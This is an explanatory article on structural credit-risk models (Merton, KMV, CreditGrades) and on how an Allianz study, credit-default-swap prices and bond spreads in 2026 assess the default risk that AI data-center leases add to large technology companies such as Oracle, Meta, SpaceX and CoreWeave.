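Nobody can look up *V* or σ. A balance sheet lists what a company paid for its data centers, less depreciation, but not what investors would pay for the whole business. Share prices are public, however, and a second equation links their volatility, σ<sub>E</sub>, to that of the assets:

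$$\sigma_E\,E = N(d_1)\,\sigma\,V$$

*A Merton-Like Approach to Pricing Debt based on a non-Gaussian Asset Model* explains that two equations are enough to find two unknowns. A computer can solve the equations instantly.

For a company with little debt, the solution is nearly simple addition. Suppose its shares are worth $2,795 billion and have a volatility of 32.2 percent, and it must repay $250 billion in five years. At 4 percent interest, that debt is worth $205 billion today, so the assets are worth about $3,000 billion. The assets are a little less volatile than the shares because part of their value belongs to lenders, whose claim hardly changes in value. Multiplying 32.2 percent by 2,795/3,000 gives an asset volatility of about 30 percent.

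### Why credit quality can slip while the spread hardly moves

Now suppose the company owed only $100 billion before it added $150 billion of leases to its debt. The table keeps the assets at $3,000 billion, their volatility at 30 percent, and both the drift and the safe interest rate at 4 percent.

| Debt | Horizon | Distance to default | Default probability over the whole period | Merton spread |
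|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 years | 5.0 | 0.00002% | Practically zero |
| $250 billion | 5 years | 3.7 | 0.012% | 0.03 basis points |
| $100 billion | 10 years | 3.5 | 0.02% | 0.04 basis points |
| $250 billion | 10 years | 2.6 | 0.5% | 1.2 basis points |

The extra debt raises the probability of default within five years from one in four million to one in 8,000, a factor of about 500. The company would fall a long way in a ranking based on this probability. But lenders would charge less than $1 million a year for the extra risk on the whole $250 billion.

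The spread is so small partly because lenders in Merton's model lose little in a default. When assets fall below $250 billion, they are usually only slightly below it, and lenders in this example recover about 86 percent of their money on average. Even if they recovered only 40 percent, the spread would be just 0.15 basis points.

Allianz expects trouble to appear in credit quality before it appears in bond prices, because the borrower is too far from default for its bond spread to react. For the same reason, a large fall in model-based credit quality can amount to very little in dollars, at least over five years.

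The probability of default depends more on the time horizon than on the amount of debt. With $250 billion of debt, going from five years to ten raises the probability about fortyfold, to 0.5 percent. The range of possible asset values widens with time, and expected growth doesn't make up for it. The assets grow by 4 percent a year on average, but a few very good outcomes pull that average up. The median shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, because the formula subtracts half the squared volatility from the average growth rate. Over 30 years, the term of some of the bonds Meta sold in October 2025, the same company would have a default probability of almost 8 percent. That figure assumes that its debt and volatility never change, which nobody can know so far ahead. But it helps explain why a 30-year lender might care about leases that a five-year lender can ignore.

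### KMV: counting past defaults

KMV kept the distance to default but estimated the probability of default from past defaults instead of a bell curve. It grouped companies by distance and counted how many in each group had defaulted. For example, if 20 of every 10,000 companies at a distance of 4 had defaulted within a year, KMV would give a company at that distance a one-year default probability of 0.2 percent.

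Kealhofer and Bohn give the example of a company with assets of $150 million, volatility of 17 percent and $75 million of debt due in a year. They call a fall in assets to $75 million a three-standard-deviation event and put its probability at 0.3 percent. They say the calculation assumes a lognormal distribution, as Merton's formula does, but that distribution gives a distance of about 4.0 standard deviations and a probability of about 0.003 percent, some 90 times lower. A small change in the way distance is measured can therefore greatly change the probability, which supports their argument that lenders have to measure default rates instead of assuming them.

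KMV also changed the default point, the level of assets at which a company defaults. A company can often survive for a while with assets worth less than its total debt, because much of that debt isn't due yet. KMV's default point therefore includes all short-term debt but only half of long-term debt. The one-half figure comes from the asset level at which companies in KMV's records tended to fail, according to the lecture notes *KMV Distance to Default*, and has no basis in theory. If the invented company owes $20 billion within a year and $230 billion later, its default point is $135 billion. Its five-year distance to default is then 4.6, compared with 3.7 in Merton's version. Long leases added to the debt also count at half their value.

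*Structural Modeling in Practice* (Bohn, 2006) lists other refinements in the commercial model. In this model, a company can default at any time, not just on one date, and dividends and interest payments reduce the assets available to lenders. For North American companies, KMV calculates asset values and volatility from three years of weekly share prices, and adjusts for events such as large debt repayments.

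Bohn, then head of research at Moody's KMV, also compared how well different models rank companies by risk. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one, the basic Merton model scored 0.65 and the full KMV model 0.80. In another sample, a crude formula that requires no equation-solving scored 0.75 and the full model 0.81. KMV had an interest in the result, but the second comparison is less flattering to its model than a seller would choose, so that comparison is probably fair.

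"KMV-inspired" suggests that Allianz borrowed the approach without the whole commercial system. The formulas are public, but Moody's main asset is its default records, which covered more than 11,700 defaults by 2019, according to Moody's Analytics' *CreditEdge Training* (2019). Even those records are of limited use for the largest technology companies, because no company worth trillions of dollars has ever defaulted, so any estimate for them relies on what happened to much smaller businesses.

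### CreditGrades: not knowing where default lies

In Merton's model, asset values move gradually, so a company well above its default level can't reach it in a few weeks, and its short-term spread is close to zero. But real companies sometimes fail suddenly, often because they owed more than outsiders knew. CreditGrades appeared in May 2002, a few months after Enron's bankruptcy. *CreditGrades Technical Document* (Finger, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2002) assumes that investors can't know a company's exact leverage until it defaults.

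In the model, the default barrier is *L* × *D*, where *D* is the debt and *L* is the share of it that lenders eventually recover. *L* is uncertain, with an average, *L̄*, of 0.5 and a percentage standard deviation, λ, of 0.3. Both figures come from data on about 300 US companies that defaulted between 1987 and 1997. For the hypothetical company with $250 billion of debt, the average barrier is $125 billion, and there is about a two-in-three chance that the true barrier lies between roughly $90 billion and $160 billion.

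The probability of surviving for *t* years is

$$P(t) = N\left(-\frac{A_t}{2} + \frac{\ln d}{A_t}\right) - d\,N\left(-\frac{A_t}{2} - \frac{\ln d}{A_t}\right)$$

$$d = \frac{V e^{\lambda^2}}{\bar{L}D}, \qquad A_t^2 = \sigma^2 t + \lambda^2$$

Here *d* measures how far the assets are above the barrier, and *A<sub>t</sub>* combines the two sources of uncertainty: σ²*t*, which grows with time, and λ², which is present from the first day. Finger and colleagues also replace Merton's pair of equations with a shortcut. They set asset value equal to the value of the shares plus *L̄D*, and asset volatility equal to share volatility multiplied by the shares' fraction of that sum.

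The uncertain barrier greatly raises the estimated default risk of an indebted company. If assets are twice the average barrier and volatility is 25 percent, the chance of default within a year rises from 0.8 percent with a fixed barrier to 6.5 percent with an uncertain one. For the hypothetical technology giant, the five-year probability rises only from about 0.002 to 0.008 percent, and the one-year probability stays practically zero. Its assets are more than 20 times the barrier, so a $40 billion error in the barrier hardly matters. CreditGrades therefore raises spreads least for the kind of company Allianz studied.

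CreditGrades also defines debt. Finger and colleagues count loans, bonds, pension shortfalls and the longer, debt-like leases that accountants then called capital leases, but not bills from suppliers. By that definition, a 15-year data center lease counts as debt once it starts, but an order for next year's chips does not. This fits the earlier inference that Allianz's models include the leases and leave out most purchase commitments.

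### The credit spread puzzle

Models of this kind have long produced spreads that are too low for safe borrowers. Huang and Huang (2012), in *How much of the corporate-treasury yield spread is due to credit risk?*, adjusted a range of structural models to match actual default losses. They found that credit risk accounts for only a small part of the spread on investment-grade bonds, and an even smaller part at short maturities. *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads* cites an earlier version of their work as finding that the share is typically 20 to 30 percent.

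The gap between actual credit spreads and those predicted by Merton's formula is widest for bonds about to mature. *Option-Based Credit Spreads* (Culp, Nozawa and Veronesi, 2014) found that investment-grade bonds with about a month left paid 62 basis points over Treasuries on average, while Merton's formula gave a spread of zero.

Researchers have argued over whether the puzzle is real. Feldhütter and Schaefer (2018), in *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle*, estimated default probabilities more precisely and found that a structural model matched investment-grade spreads well. Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2020), in *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?*, found that the match disappeared when they used the market value of debt, as the theory requires, instead of its book value. They argue that the model omits sudden jumps in asset value, a risk lenders charge a lot to bear.

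The newest evidence favors the view that the puzzle is real. In *The Global Credit Spread Puzzle*, Huang, Nozawa and Shi (2025) studied bonds from eight rich countries between 1997 and 2017. They sorted the bonds into 24 groups by country and rating and tried three estimates of the default barrier for each group. The model's spreads were significantly too low in 53 of the 72 cases. With one of the barrier estimates, adding the cost of trading hard-to-sell bonds reduced the number of groups with spreads that were too low from 17 to six. For British bonds rated AA or better, an average shortfall of 27 basis points disappeared.

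Culp and colleagues doubt that illiquidity is the main cause. They imagined a company that owns only the S&P 500 share index and borrows against it. Its debt is equivalent to a Treasury bond minus a put option on the index, both of which trade on markets. These hypothetical bonds had spreads about as large as those of real bonds, even though they were much easier to trade. This suggests that investors pay heavily for protection against crashes. Both explanations can be partly right, since a bond that is expensive to sell is especially unwelcome in a crash.

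KMV's successors deal with the shortfall by adding to the spread directly. Moody's starts with its measured default probability, then adds compensation for market-wide risk and a premium that depends on the company's size. It also estimates a spread above zero even for a company with no default risk. CreditGrades raises short-term spreads by treating the default barrier as uncertain, and its designers chose its volatility measure to match market prices of default insurance.

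The shortfall makes growth rates hard to compare. Suppose a bond's market spread is 25 basis points, of which 20 have nothing to do with the borrower's own default risk. If that risk rises sixfold, the part of the spread that reflects it goes from 5 to 30 basis points, but the whole spread only doubles, to 50. A model that leaves out the other 20 would show a sixfold rise, and someone could wrongly conclude that the market had missed most of the increase in risk. This matters for Allianz because it compares growth in modeled spreads with growth in market spreads.

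### How much depends on share-price volatility

Assuming $250 billion of debt and a five-year horizon, raising the invented company's asset volatility from 30 to 40 percent lifts its default probability from 0.012 to 0.53 percent. If volatility stayed at 30 percent, the company's debt would have to more than double, to about $530 billion, to raise the probability as much. The estimated default probability may therefore reflect recent stock market volatility more than the risk of the leases.

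The result also depends on how far back volatility is measured. Finger and colleagues tested several periods against 6,194 prices of default insurance on 122 US companies from May 2000 to August 2001. Estimates based mainly on recent weeks did badly. The best period was 1,000 trading days, or about four years, and 88 percent of the estimates based on it came within 10 percentage points of the volatility that the market price implied. But these estimates tended to be too low for the safest companies, and they repeatedly missed by a wide margin for some companies, including Exxon, Eli Lilly and Wal-Mart. Only ten of the 122 companies had a rating of AA or better, so the test offers limited support for using the model on companies like Microsoft and Alphabet.

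SpaceX has been public only since June 2026, so a calculation for the middle of that year can use only weeks of share prices. Bohn warns that newly listed companies have unusually volatile shares, which makes their assets look riskier than they are. KMV addresses this by blending a company's own volatility with what is typical for its size, industry and country.

A few years of steadily rising share prices can also hide risk. They lower measured volatility and raise the asset value, so a company can sign many new leases without its distance to default shrinking. A fall in the stock market would undo both effects within weeks, but the leases would run for another 15 years.

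### The asset that comes with the lease

The example counts $150 billion of leases as a liability but leaves assets at $3,000 billion. But a tenant also gains the right to use the data centers, so counting only the liability overstates the risk.

The mistake is small for a very large company. The extra $150 billion, due in five years, is worth $123 billion today, and adding that to the assets lowers the default probability from 0.012 to about 0.010 percent. The mistake matters far more at a company whose leases are large compared with its value. For example, a company might have $500 billion of assets and debt that rises from $100 billion to $350 billion, all due in five years. Its default probability is 31 percent if the leases bring no assets, and 16 percent if they bring assets worth what the company will pay for them.

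The standard method partly corrects for this. Asset value is the value of the shares plus the debt, so a modeller who adds the leases to the debt and solves the equations again, instead of only raising *D* and holding *V* fixed, gets a higher asset value too. This method has a flaw if it uses past share volatility, because it spreads the same swings in share value over a larger total and makes the assets look less volatile just as the company takes on more AI projects. For the invented giant, this halves the default probability again, to about 0.005 percent.

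Karoui (2026), in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, written for the bond investor PIMCO, argues that borrowing for AI can raise the value of a company's assets and still leave its lenders worse off, because debt rises too and the payoff becomes more uncertain. Shareholders may like the uncertainty because their shares work like an option, which is worth more when the outcome is less certain. Lenders are in the position of having sold an option, so the same uncertainty hurts them. How much the leased data centers protect lenders depends on what the buildings would be worth in a slump, and a fair rent in 2026 is weak evidence of that.

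Timing creates a separate error. Merton's formula assumes a single payment on one date, but rent on a data center may run for 15 years or more. Treating all of the rent as due in year five overstates what the company will owe by then, because two-thirds of the rent on a 15-year lease would not yet be due. But excluding everything after year five leaves out most of what the company has promised to pay.

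## What the models found, with and without the hidden obligations

When Allianz's models count only recognised debt, most of the eight companies look about as safe as their official ratings suggest. When Allianz adds the off-balance-sheet obligations, credit quality falls by one to two letter grades and the average model spread rises six-fold. Allianz's figures imply a rise from about 2 basis points to about 12, which is still well below the average of about 50 that default insurance on the companies costs.

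### Recognised debt alone

In mid-2026 the companies' recognised debt ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 percent of the value of their assets. Even at 6.8 percent, a company's assets could lose 93 percent of their value and still cover its debt. Allianz finds that such low leverage fits ratings between Aaa and A, and that its models' results mostly match market prices and the rating agencies' ratings.

The models rate Meta, Oracle and SpaceX below their official ratings. Allianz attributes this to high leverage at Meta and to volatile shares at Oracle and SpaceX. S&P, which rates Oracle BBB, instead attributes Oracle's weakness to low cash flow and high leverage, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). The explanations are compatible, since doubts about a company's debts can make its shares volatile. The result for SpaceX is less reliable because its shares had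 traded for only a few weeks.

Without the hidden obligations, the models rate Meta Baa, two letter grades below S&P's rating of AA−. Adding the obligations lowers the model grade by one more letter. Most of the gap between Meta's S&P rating and its final model grade therefore exists before the obligations are counted.

Leverage of 6.8 percent or less also seems too low to lead to a Baa rating. With the 30 percent asset volatility of the invented company in the previous section, Merton's formula gives a borrower with that leverage a default probability of about 0.004 percent over five years. At 40 percent volatility, the probability is about 0.3 percent. Companies rated Baa have defaulted considerably more often than that. Allianz may therefore have graded companies by comparing them with other borrowers, or used a harsher version of the models than the textbook one.

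### With the obligations added

When Allianz includes the hidden obligations, the debt of Microsoft and Meta roughly quadruples at each company. Microsoft falls from Aaa to A, and Meta falls from Baa to Ba, which is below investment grade. Microsoft's fall is two letter grades, or four to six notches, depending on where in the A range it lands. Meta's could be anything from one notch (Baa3 to Ba1) to five (Baa1 to Ba3).

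Allianz describes the fall of one to two grades as an average for the panel. But in the Dutch press release, Johan Geeroms of Allianz Trade attributed it to "several" companies, according to Analist.nl. His version fits the examples better. For the average to be at least one grade, the eight companies would have to lose at least eight grades in total. Microsoft and Meta account for three, so the other six would have to lose at least five between them, and Apple, which has signed few AI contracts, probably loses nothing.

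A fall of this size can still leave a company very safe. If the invented company's debt quadruples from $100 billion to $400 billion, its chance of default within five years is only about one in 1,000.

### How the companies rank among US borrowers

Allianz also ranked the eight companies against US corporate borrowers in general by model-based credit quality. The strongest is at the 97th percentile and the weakest is at the 2nd. The average is near the 62nd, which Allianz calls "barely better than a median credit".

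The weakest company lowers this average considerably. The other seven average about the 71st percentile. Allianz's summary does not name the weakest company, but Oracle and SpaceX are the most likely candidates because their shares are volatile.

A rank can also exaggerate small differences between safe borrowers. In the previous section's example, the extra debt that would move a company far down a ranking added only 0.03 basis points to its five-year spread.

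The median company is still quite safe if Allianz compared only investment-grade borrowers, but weaker if it included speculative-grade ones, which would make a place near the 62nd percentile more worrying. Allianz refers only to the "broad corporate credit universe" and the "US corporate universe", and either phrase could cover both kinds of borrower.

Allianz advises investors to compare a company's rank by credit quality with its rank by spread. If a borrower of middling quality pays one of the lowest spreads, its lenders earn too little for the risk. The panel passes a crude version of this test. In mid-July 2026, an index of default insurance on investment-grade companies stood at 51 basis points, according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). The panel averaged about 50, so borrowers of slightly better than middling quality were paying a middling spread. The comparison would look worse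 for the panel if Allianz's ranking includes speculative-grade companies, because insurance on the median borrower would then cost more than 51 basis points.

### The stress tests

Allianz tested a 10 percent fall in share prices, a 10 percentage point rise in volatility and a 50 percent increase in debt, all at once. The companies' distance to default fell by an average of two standard deviations, and their model spreads rose by about 20 basis points. In a separate test, Allianz added leases equal to 150 percent of debt and changed nothing else. Spreads rose by only about 10 basis points, with large differences between companies.

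The invented company helps show which of these changes matters most. It starts with $100 billion of debt due in five years, $3,000 billion of assets and asset volatility of 30 percent. In each row, asset value is the value of the shares plus the present value of the debt. The 10-point rise is in asset volatility.

| Change | Distance to default |
|---|---|
| None | 5.03 |
| Share value down 10% | 4.88 |
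| Debt up 50% | 4.45 |
| Leases worth 150% of debt | 3.73 |
| Volatility up 10 points | 3.58 |
| Shares, debt (up 50%) and volatility together | 3.03 |

The combined shock reduces the distance to default by two standard deviations, as Allianz reports for its panel, and most of the reduction comes from higher volatility. The fall in share prices has little effect by itself. If the shares lost half their value but became no more volatile, the distance would shrink only to about 4.0. But shares usually become more volatile when they fall that far.

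After the combined shock, the invented company's spread is only about 0.5 basis points on five-year debt and 8 on ten-year debt, compared with Allianz's average increase of 20. Weaker companies or longer horizons must therefore drive much of that average. The same is true of the leases, where an average rise of 10 basis points across eight companies means a total of 80. If five of them moved by 1 point each, the other three would have to move by 25 each.

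Allianz calls the combined shock "severe", but two of its three parts are fairly mild. The companies' long-term debt had just grown by 86 percent in a year, well above the 50 percent in the test. A 10 percent fall in share prices is also common for a single company. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) cites a fall of that size in Meta's shares in late July, when Meta reported higher AI costs and missed a forecast. A simultaneous 10 percent fall in the shares of eight of the world's largest companies would be more unusual, though hardly extreme.

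The resulting losses for bondholders are small. A spread increase of 20 basis points takes about 0.9 percent off the price of a five-year bond, 1.5 percent off a ten-year one and 3 percent off a 30-year one. At 5 percent interest, the holder of the ten-year bond earns back the loss in less than four months.

Wider spreads would matter more to investors who measure their results against government bonds. In its July report on credit markets, Allianz Trade estimated that a yield of about 5.2 percent could largely offset a rise of 30 to 50 basis points in spreads, but that the extra yield over Treasuries gave little protection against a rise of even 10. A lender earning 75 basis points a year more than Treasuries would lose about 0.77 percent on a ten-year bond if its spread widened by 10 basis points, which is more than a year's extra yield. The leases alone would cause a loss of that size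 if market spreads moved as much as the modeled ones.

### What happened in mid-2022

Allianz calls mid-2022 "the natural stress test". The companies owed far less then, yet the models still showed them as vulnerable. Allianz concludes that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices. (SpaceX had no publicly traded shares in 2022, so this comparison probably covers at most seven companies.)

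The table above shows a similar result for the invented company. Its distance to default is 3.58 with $100 billion of debt and high volatility, and 3.73 with $250 billion of debt and a calm market. It is closer to default in the first case, despite having less than half the debt, because its shares swing more. With both the larger debt and the higher volatility, the distance falls to 2.60. A repeat of the 2022 market would therefore bring the companies closer to default in 2026 than it did in 2022.

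Interest rates have only a small effect in the models. Higher rates slightly reduce default risk, which may seem backwards, because a higher safe rate usually goes with a higher assumed growth rate for the company's assets. If both rise from 4 to 6 percent, the invented company's distance to default increases by about 0.15. Real bondholders lost money when rates rose in 2022. Georgiou and Dixmier's *Readying for the reset* attributes most of the bond market's first-quarter losses to rising interest rates, with wider credit spreads adding to the losses in the second quarter. Allianz's finding concerns the risk of default, and bondholders can lose a lot of money to interest rates while that risk stays the same.

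According to Allianz, rising share values and low volatility had improved the companies' ranks by mid-2026, and the companies were "spending" that improvement on new debt. Volatility can return to its 2022 level in a few weeks, so Allianz advises investors to watch it.

### Why AI profits would help lenders little

If AI is very profitable, spreads would narrow only slightly, according to Allianz. The main reason is that the modeled default risk is already close to zero. If AI success added 50 percent to the invented company's assets after it took on the leases, its distance to default would rise by 0.6, but its five-year spread could narrow by no more than 0.03 basis points, its starting level. The panel's average model spread, if it is about 12 basis points with the obligations, can't narrow by more than that.

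Another reason is that the companies keep signing new contracts. Karoui argues that borrowing for AI can help shareholders at lenders' expense, and cites market prices from the spring of 2026, when the large cloud companies' shares did better than the S&P 500 but their long bonds did worse than the rest of the investment-grade market. Karoui expects this gap to last until the companies' borrowing levels off. Karoui's article supports Allianz's argument, but Allianz owns Karoui's employer, PIMCO, so it is not fully independent.

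Market prices imply a larger possible improvement than the models do. The panel's average price of default insurance rose from about 22 basis points in mid-2025 to about 50 a year later, so it could fall by about 28 if AI profits restored lenders' earlier confidence. Large profits would also let the companies pay for more of their data centers in cash, but a calculation that takes debt growth as given omits that benefit.

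### Whether the market has underpriced the obligations

Allianz argues that investors recognize that the risk is rising but underestimate how much. It points out that the price of default insurance slightly more than doubled in a year, while modeled spreads rose six-fold with the obligations included. Analist.nl similarly says that risk premiums have not grown in proportion to the companies' obligations. ACREDIA also expects spreads to keep widening.

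The stress test makes it possible to turn the six-fold rise into basis points. If the model spread on recognised debt is *x*, and the leases raise it to 6*x* by adding about 10 basis points, then

$$6x - x \approx 10, \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 2 \quad\text{and}\quad 6x \approx 12$$

The market price of about 50 basis points is four times the model spread with the leases included. Adding the 20 basis points from the combined shock would raise the model spread only to about 32, although the true figure could be somewhat higher because the shocks would reinforce each other. By these numbers, lenders already receive more than the model spread, and the claim of underpricing depends entirely on how fast the two figures grew.

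This is an inference from Allianz's summary, and the company-by-company spreads in the full paper could show that it is wrong. It assumes that the six-fold rise and the 10 basis points describe the same leases and the same average. As Allianz words it, the six-fold rise could also cover the whole year to mid-2026, including the growth in ordinary debt, and the increase would then be larger than 10 basis points. But a six-fold rise that ended above 50 basis points would have to start above 8 and add more than 40, which is more than four times the effect of the leases in Allianz's own test.

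Growth rates would still be good evidence if market prices ought to rise in proportion to model spreads. They probably should not, because part of the price of default insurance pays for things other than the borrower's own default risk. Let *f* be the share of the mid-2025 price of 22 basis points that grows with modeled default risk. If that share rises six-fold and the rest stays the same, the price should become

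$$22(1-f) + 6 \times 22f = 22 + 110f$$

| Share that grows with default risk | Justified price in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| 9% (the models' 2 basis points) | 32 basis points |
| 20% | 44 |
| 25% | 50 |
| 30% | 55 |
| 100% | 132 |

So the market has underpriced the obligations only if more than about a quarter of the old price reflected default risk. In the research on the credit spread puzzle covered in the previous section, default risk typically accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the spread on investment-grade bonds. That range gives a justified price of 44 to 55 basis points, and the actual price of 50 is near the middle. The share may be higher for default insurance, since a buyer of insurance doesn't have to own a bond that is hard to sell, and a higher share would favor Allianz's case.

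The last row assumes full proportionality, which gives an implausible average of 132 basis points, more than two and a half times the price for investment-grade companies generally. That average would be hard to reconcile with Allianz's ranking, which places the panel slightly above the median borrower, unless the ranking includes a great many speculative-grade companies.

The average also depends heavily on one company, Oracle. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose from under 50 basis points to 189 in the year to July 2026, according to MUFG. If Allianz's average covers all eight companies, their increases add up to about 224 basis points, and Oracle accounts for about 140 of them. In that case, the average for the other seven rose only from about 19 to about 30. That increase is still close, in basis points, to what the leases add in Allianz's models, but it is much smaller than "more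 than doubled" suggests.

### The best reply on Allianz's behalf

Allianz could answer that the level of a model spread means little. For decades, structural models have given spreads that are too low for safe borrowers, so 12 basis points was never a fair price for lending to these companies. The models are good at ranking borrowers and detecting changes in risk, and they show risk rising quickly.

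The part of the price unrelated to expected default losses arguably should have risen. Lenders charge more for the risk of losses that come in a general crash, when their other investments are also losing money. In 2025 a default by Microsoft or Meta would have required some unforeseen disaster. After another year of AI contracts, the most likely cause is a collapse in AI income that hurts all the companies at once and takes much of the stock market with it, so lenders should receive more compensation for each unit of default risk. For the 50 basis points to be exactly right, the 20 that the models don't explain would have to have grown to 38. Allianz's summary doesn't show whether that is too little or too much.

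Some of the rise in market prices may also have had little to do with the leases. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, default insurance on the large cloud companies became more expensive partly because they were selling so many bonds. If half of the 28-point increase came from this extra supply, only 14 points would reflect greater risk, which is still more than the 10 in the models, but by a small margin.

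Allianz has a better argument about the time horizon. The most commonly quoted default insurance lasts five years, while many of the leases run for 15 to 20 and some have yet to begin. Allianz notes that lenders already demand much more for ten-year bonds than for five-year ones, and it expects the concern to spread to shorter maturities. So a price of 50 basis points could be fair for five years but of little help in judging whether a 30-year bond pays enough.

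Lenders could also be underpricing risk at particular companies even if the average is right. Meta is the obvious candidate, since the models place it below investment grade but its lenders charge it far less than a speculative-grade borrower. But the models already put Meta two letter grades below S&P's rating on recognised debt alone. An investor who concludes from this that Meta's bonds are too expensive is therefore trusting the models over S&P even before counting the leases.

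## What bond and credit-default-swap prices say

Insurance against a default by Oracle cost about 385 basis points a year on 4 December 2026, twice as much as in mid-July. The average spread on US investment-grade bonds was 76 basis points in July and in the high 70s at the end of November. Lenders have become much more worried about Oracle but are not charging companies in general noticeably more. Insurance on the strongest of the eight companies Allianz studied has also risen to record prices, but from a low level, and investors disagree about how significant the rise is.

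### Default insurance, company by company

According to Allianz, the average price of default insurance on the panel rose from about 22 basis points in mid-2025 to about 50 in mid-2026. The table gives the yearly price of five-year insurance, in basis points.

| | Earlier | 17 July 2026 | 15 October | 25 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Under 50 (mid-2025) | 189 | 288 | 377 | 385 |
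| SpaceX | 110 (June 2026) | 158 | – | 296 | – |
| Meta | – | 76 | Record high | – | – |
| Alphabet | – | 57 | Record high | – | – |
| Amazon | – | 57 | Record high | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | 48 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | – | Record high | – | – |
| CoreWeave | 360 (September 2025) | – | Over 1,000 | 1,314 | – |

The July prices come from MUFG, whose chart labels the four safest cloud companies by S&P rating instead of name. Microsoft is the AAA company and Meta the AA− one, while Alphabet and Amazon have the same price. The October prices come from a Reuters story on KSL, *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, which gives no figures for the four record highs but describes them as much lower than Oracle's price. The November prices come from Duprey (2026), *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*.

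S&P unexpectedly cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, on 9 July. The price of Oracle's credit-default swaps rose 73 percent in the three months to 25 November, so it must have been about 218 in late August, shortly before the Allianz study came out. By late November, swap prices for Oracle and SpaceX were typical of companies rated deep in junk territory, although both still had investment-grade ratings. Oracle's swap price hit its December record on a day when the company's shares fell 7.8 percent, after reports that its customer OpenAI had missed a quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

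These prices are only accurate to within about 20 basis points. Duprey gives 377 basis points for Oracle on 25 November, while 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives 356.

The July prices are also hard to reconcile with an average of 50 basis points across all eight companies. Prices for the six that MUFG covers add up to 585, so the average for eight would be at least 73 even if Apple and Nvidia cost nothing to insure. Allianz may have used prices from before Oracle's downgrade, or it may have left out Oracle and SpaceX. Without those two, the other six would average about 50 if Apple and Nvidia cost 30 each.

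If Allianz did leave them out, Oracle had no part in the doubling, and lenders had become more worried about even the safest companies. If Oracle was in the average and caused most of the rise, swaps on the other seven companies should have cost only about 30 basis points each, but the cheapest in MUFG's figures cost 48.

### How a bondholder loses money without a default

Allianz's main worry is a fall in bond prices, and a bond's duration gives a quick estimate of how large it would be. Duration measures how sensitive the price is to the yield. A bond with a duration of 8 loses about 8 percent of its price for each percentage point that its yield rises, and many ten-year bonds have a duration close to that. If the spread on such a bond widens by 50 basis points while Treasury yields stay the same, the change in price is

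$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx -8 \times 0.005 = -4\%$$

A pension fund that holds $10 million of the bond has lost about $400,000 on paper, even though the company has made every payment. If the fund bought the bond at a spread of 80 basis points, it would need five years of that extra yield to catch up with a fund that had bought Treasuries.

SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds on 23 June 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading, and within a month investors were demanding wider spreads. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes no change in Treasury yields.

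| SpaceX bond | Spread at sale, 23 June | Spread on 17 July | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 110 | 142 | 1% |
| 7 years | 130 | 170 | 2% |
| 10 years | 140 | 192 | 4% |
| 20 years | 165 | 234 | 7% |
| 30 years | 175 | 238 | 8% |

SpaceX did not miss a payment in those 24 days, and none of its financial news was bad enough to make default likely. The ten-year bond's spread widened by 52 basis points, almost exactly the change in the example.

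### Why long bonds pay so much more

A spread curve shows how much extra yield a company pays at each maturity. SpaceX's curve was steep when the company sold the bonds and then became steeper, as the gap between its five-year and 30-year spreads grew from 65 to 96 basis points.

The ten-year spread is roughly an average over two periods, so it is possible to work out what lenders charge for the later one. If they charge 142 basis points a year for the first five years and 192 on average over ten, the charge for years six to ten is

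$$\frac{10 \times 192 - 5 \times 142}{5} = 242$$

The same method gives about 261 for years 11 to 30. Lenders therefore charge far more for the early 2030s than for the years before, but only a little more for the decades after that. Allianz takes a steep curve to mean that lenders see the long horizon as the main risk. This makes sense for AI, because the companies' existing businesses can support them for several years, but nobody knows what a data center will earn in 2035.

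Allianz estimates that ten-year bonds pay lenders around 2 percentage points a year more than Treasuries. SpaceX's bonds pay about that much, but dollar bonds from investment-grade technology companies paid an average of only 0.83 percentage points over Treasuries in July. The premium on a ten-year bond from Microsoft or Alphabet is probably much less than 2 points.

A steep curve can also result when companies sell a lot of new long-term bonds. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui subtracts each cloud company's ten-year spread from its 30-year spread and averages the results. By late May 2026, this gap had grown at the big cloud companies but not at other non-financial companies. The cloud companies had sold 13 percent of that year's new ten-year bonds and more than 30 percent of the new 30-year bonds. Karoui concludes that investors demanded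 higher spreads at the maturities where the companies were borrowing most.

BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) describes a similar imbalance. The cloud companies account for about 4 percent of outstanding investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds that run for 30 years or longer. An insurer that already holds many 30-year Meta bonds may want a lower price before it buys more, even if it thinks Meta is as safe as before.

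### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's bond and credit-default-swap prices show that lenders seriously expect it to default. It rents out data-center capacity, loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. Unlike Alphabet or Microsoft, it has no large older business whose profits could pay that debt.

Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost 630 basis points around November 2025, according to Connect CRE. The price passed 1,000 basis points in mid-October 2026, when CoreWeave's shares fell 15 percent in a day and its bonds due in 2032 traded at 77 cents on the dollar. One of its five-year bonds yielded about 15 percent that month. By 25 November the insurance cost 1,314 basis points, which Duprey translates into a 68 percent chance of default within five years.

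A simple formula gives nearly the same result. If insurance costs *s* a year and lenders recover a share *R* of their money after a default, the implied chance of default within five years is

$$p = 1 - e^{-5s/(1-R)}$$

| | Price used (basis points) | Implied five-year default probability, if lenders recover 40% |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, November | 1,314 | 67% |
| Oracle, December | 385 | 27% |
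| SpaceX, November | 296 | 22% |
| Meta, July | 76 | 6% |
| Microsoft, July | 48 | 4% |

These probabilities are too high as forecasts, since the prices include the sellers' profit. The one-in-25 chance of Microsoft failing by 2031 is especially implausible. Microsoft is one of only two companies with a AAA rating, so few lenders can believe that figure, and much of the price must reflect something other than the risk of failure.

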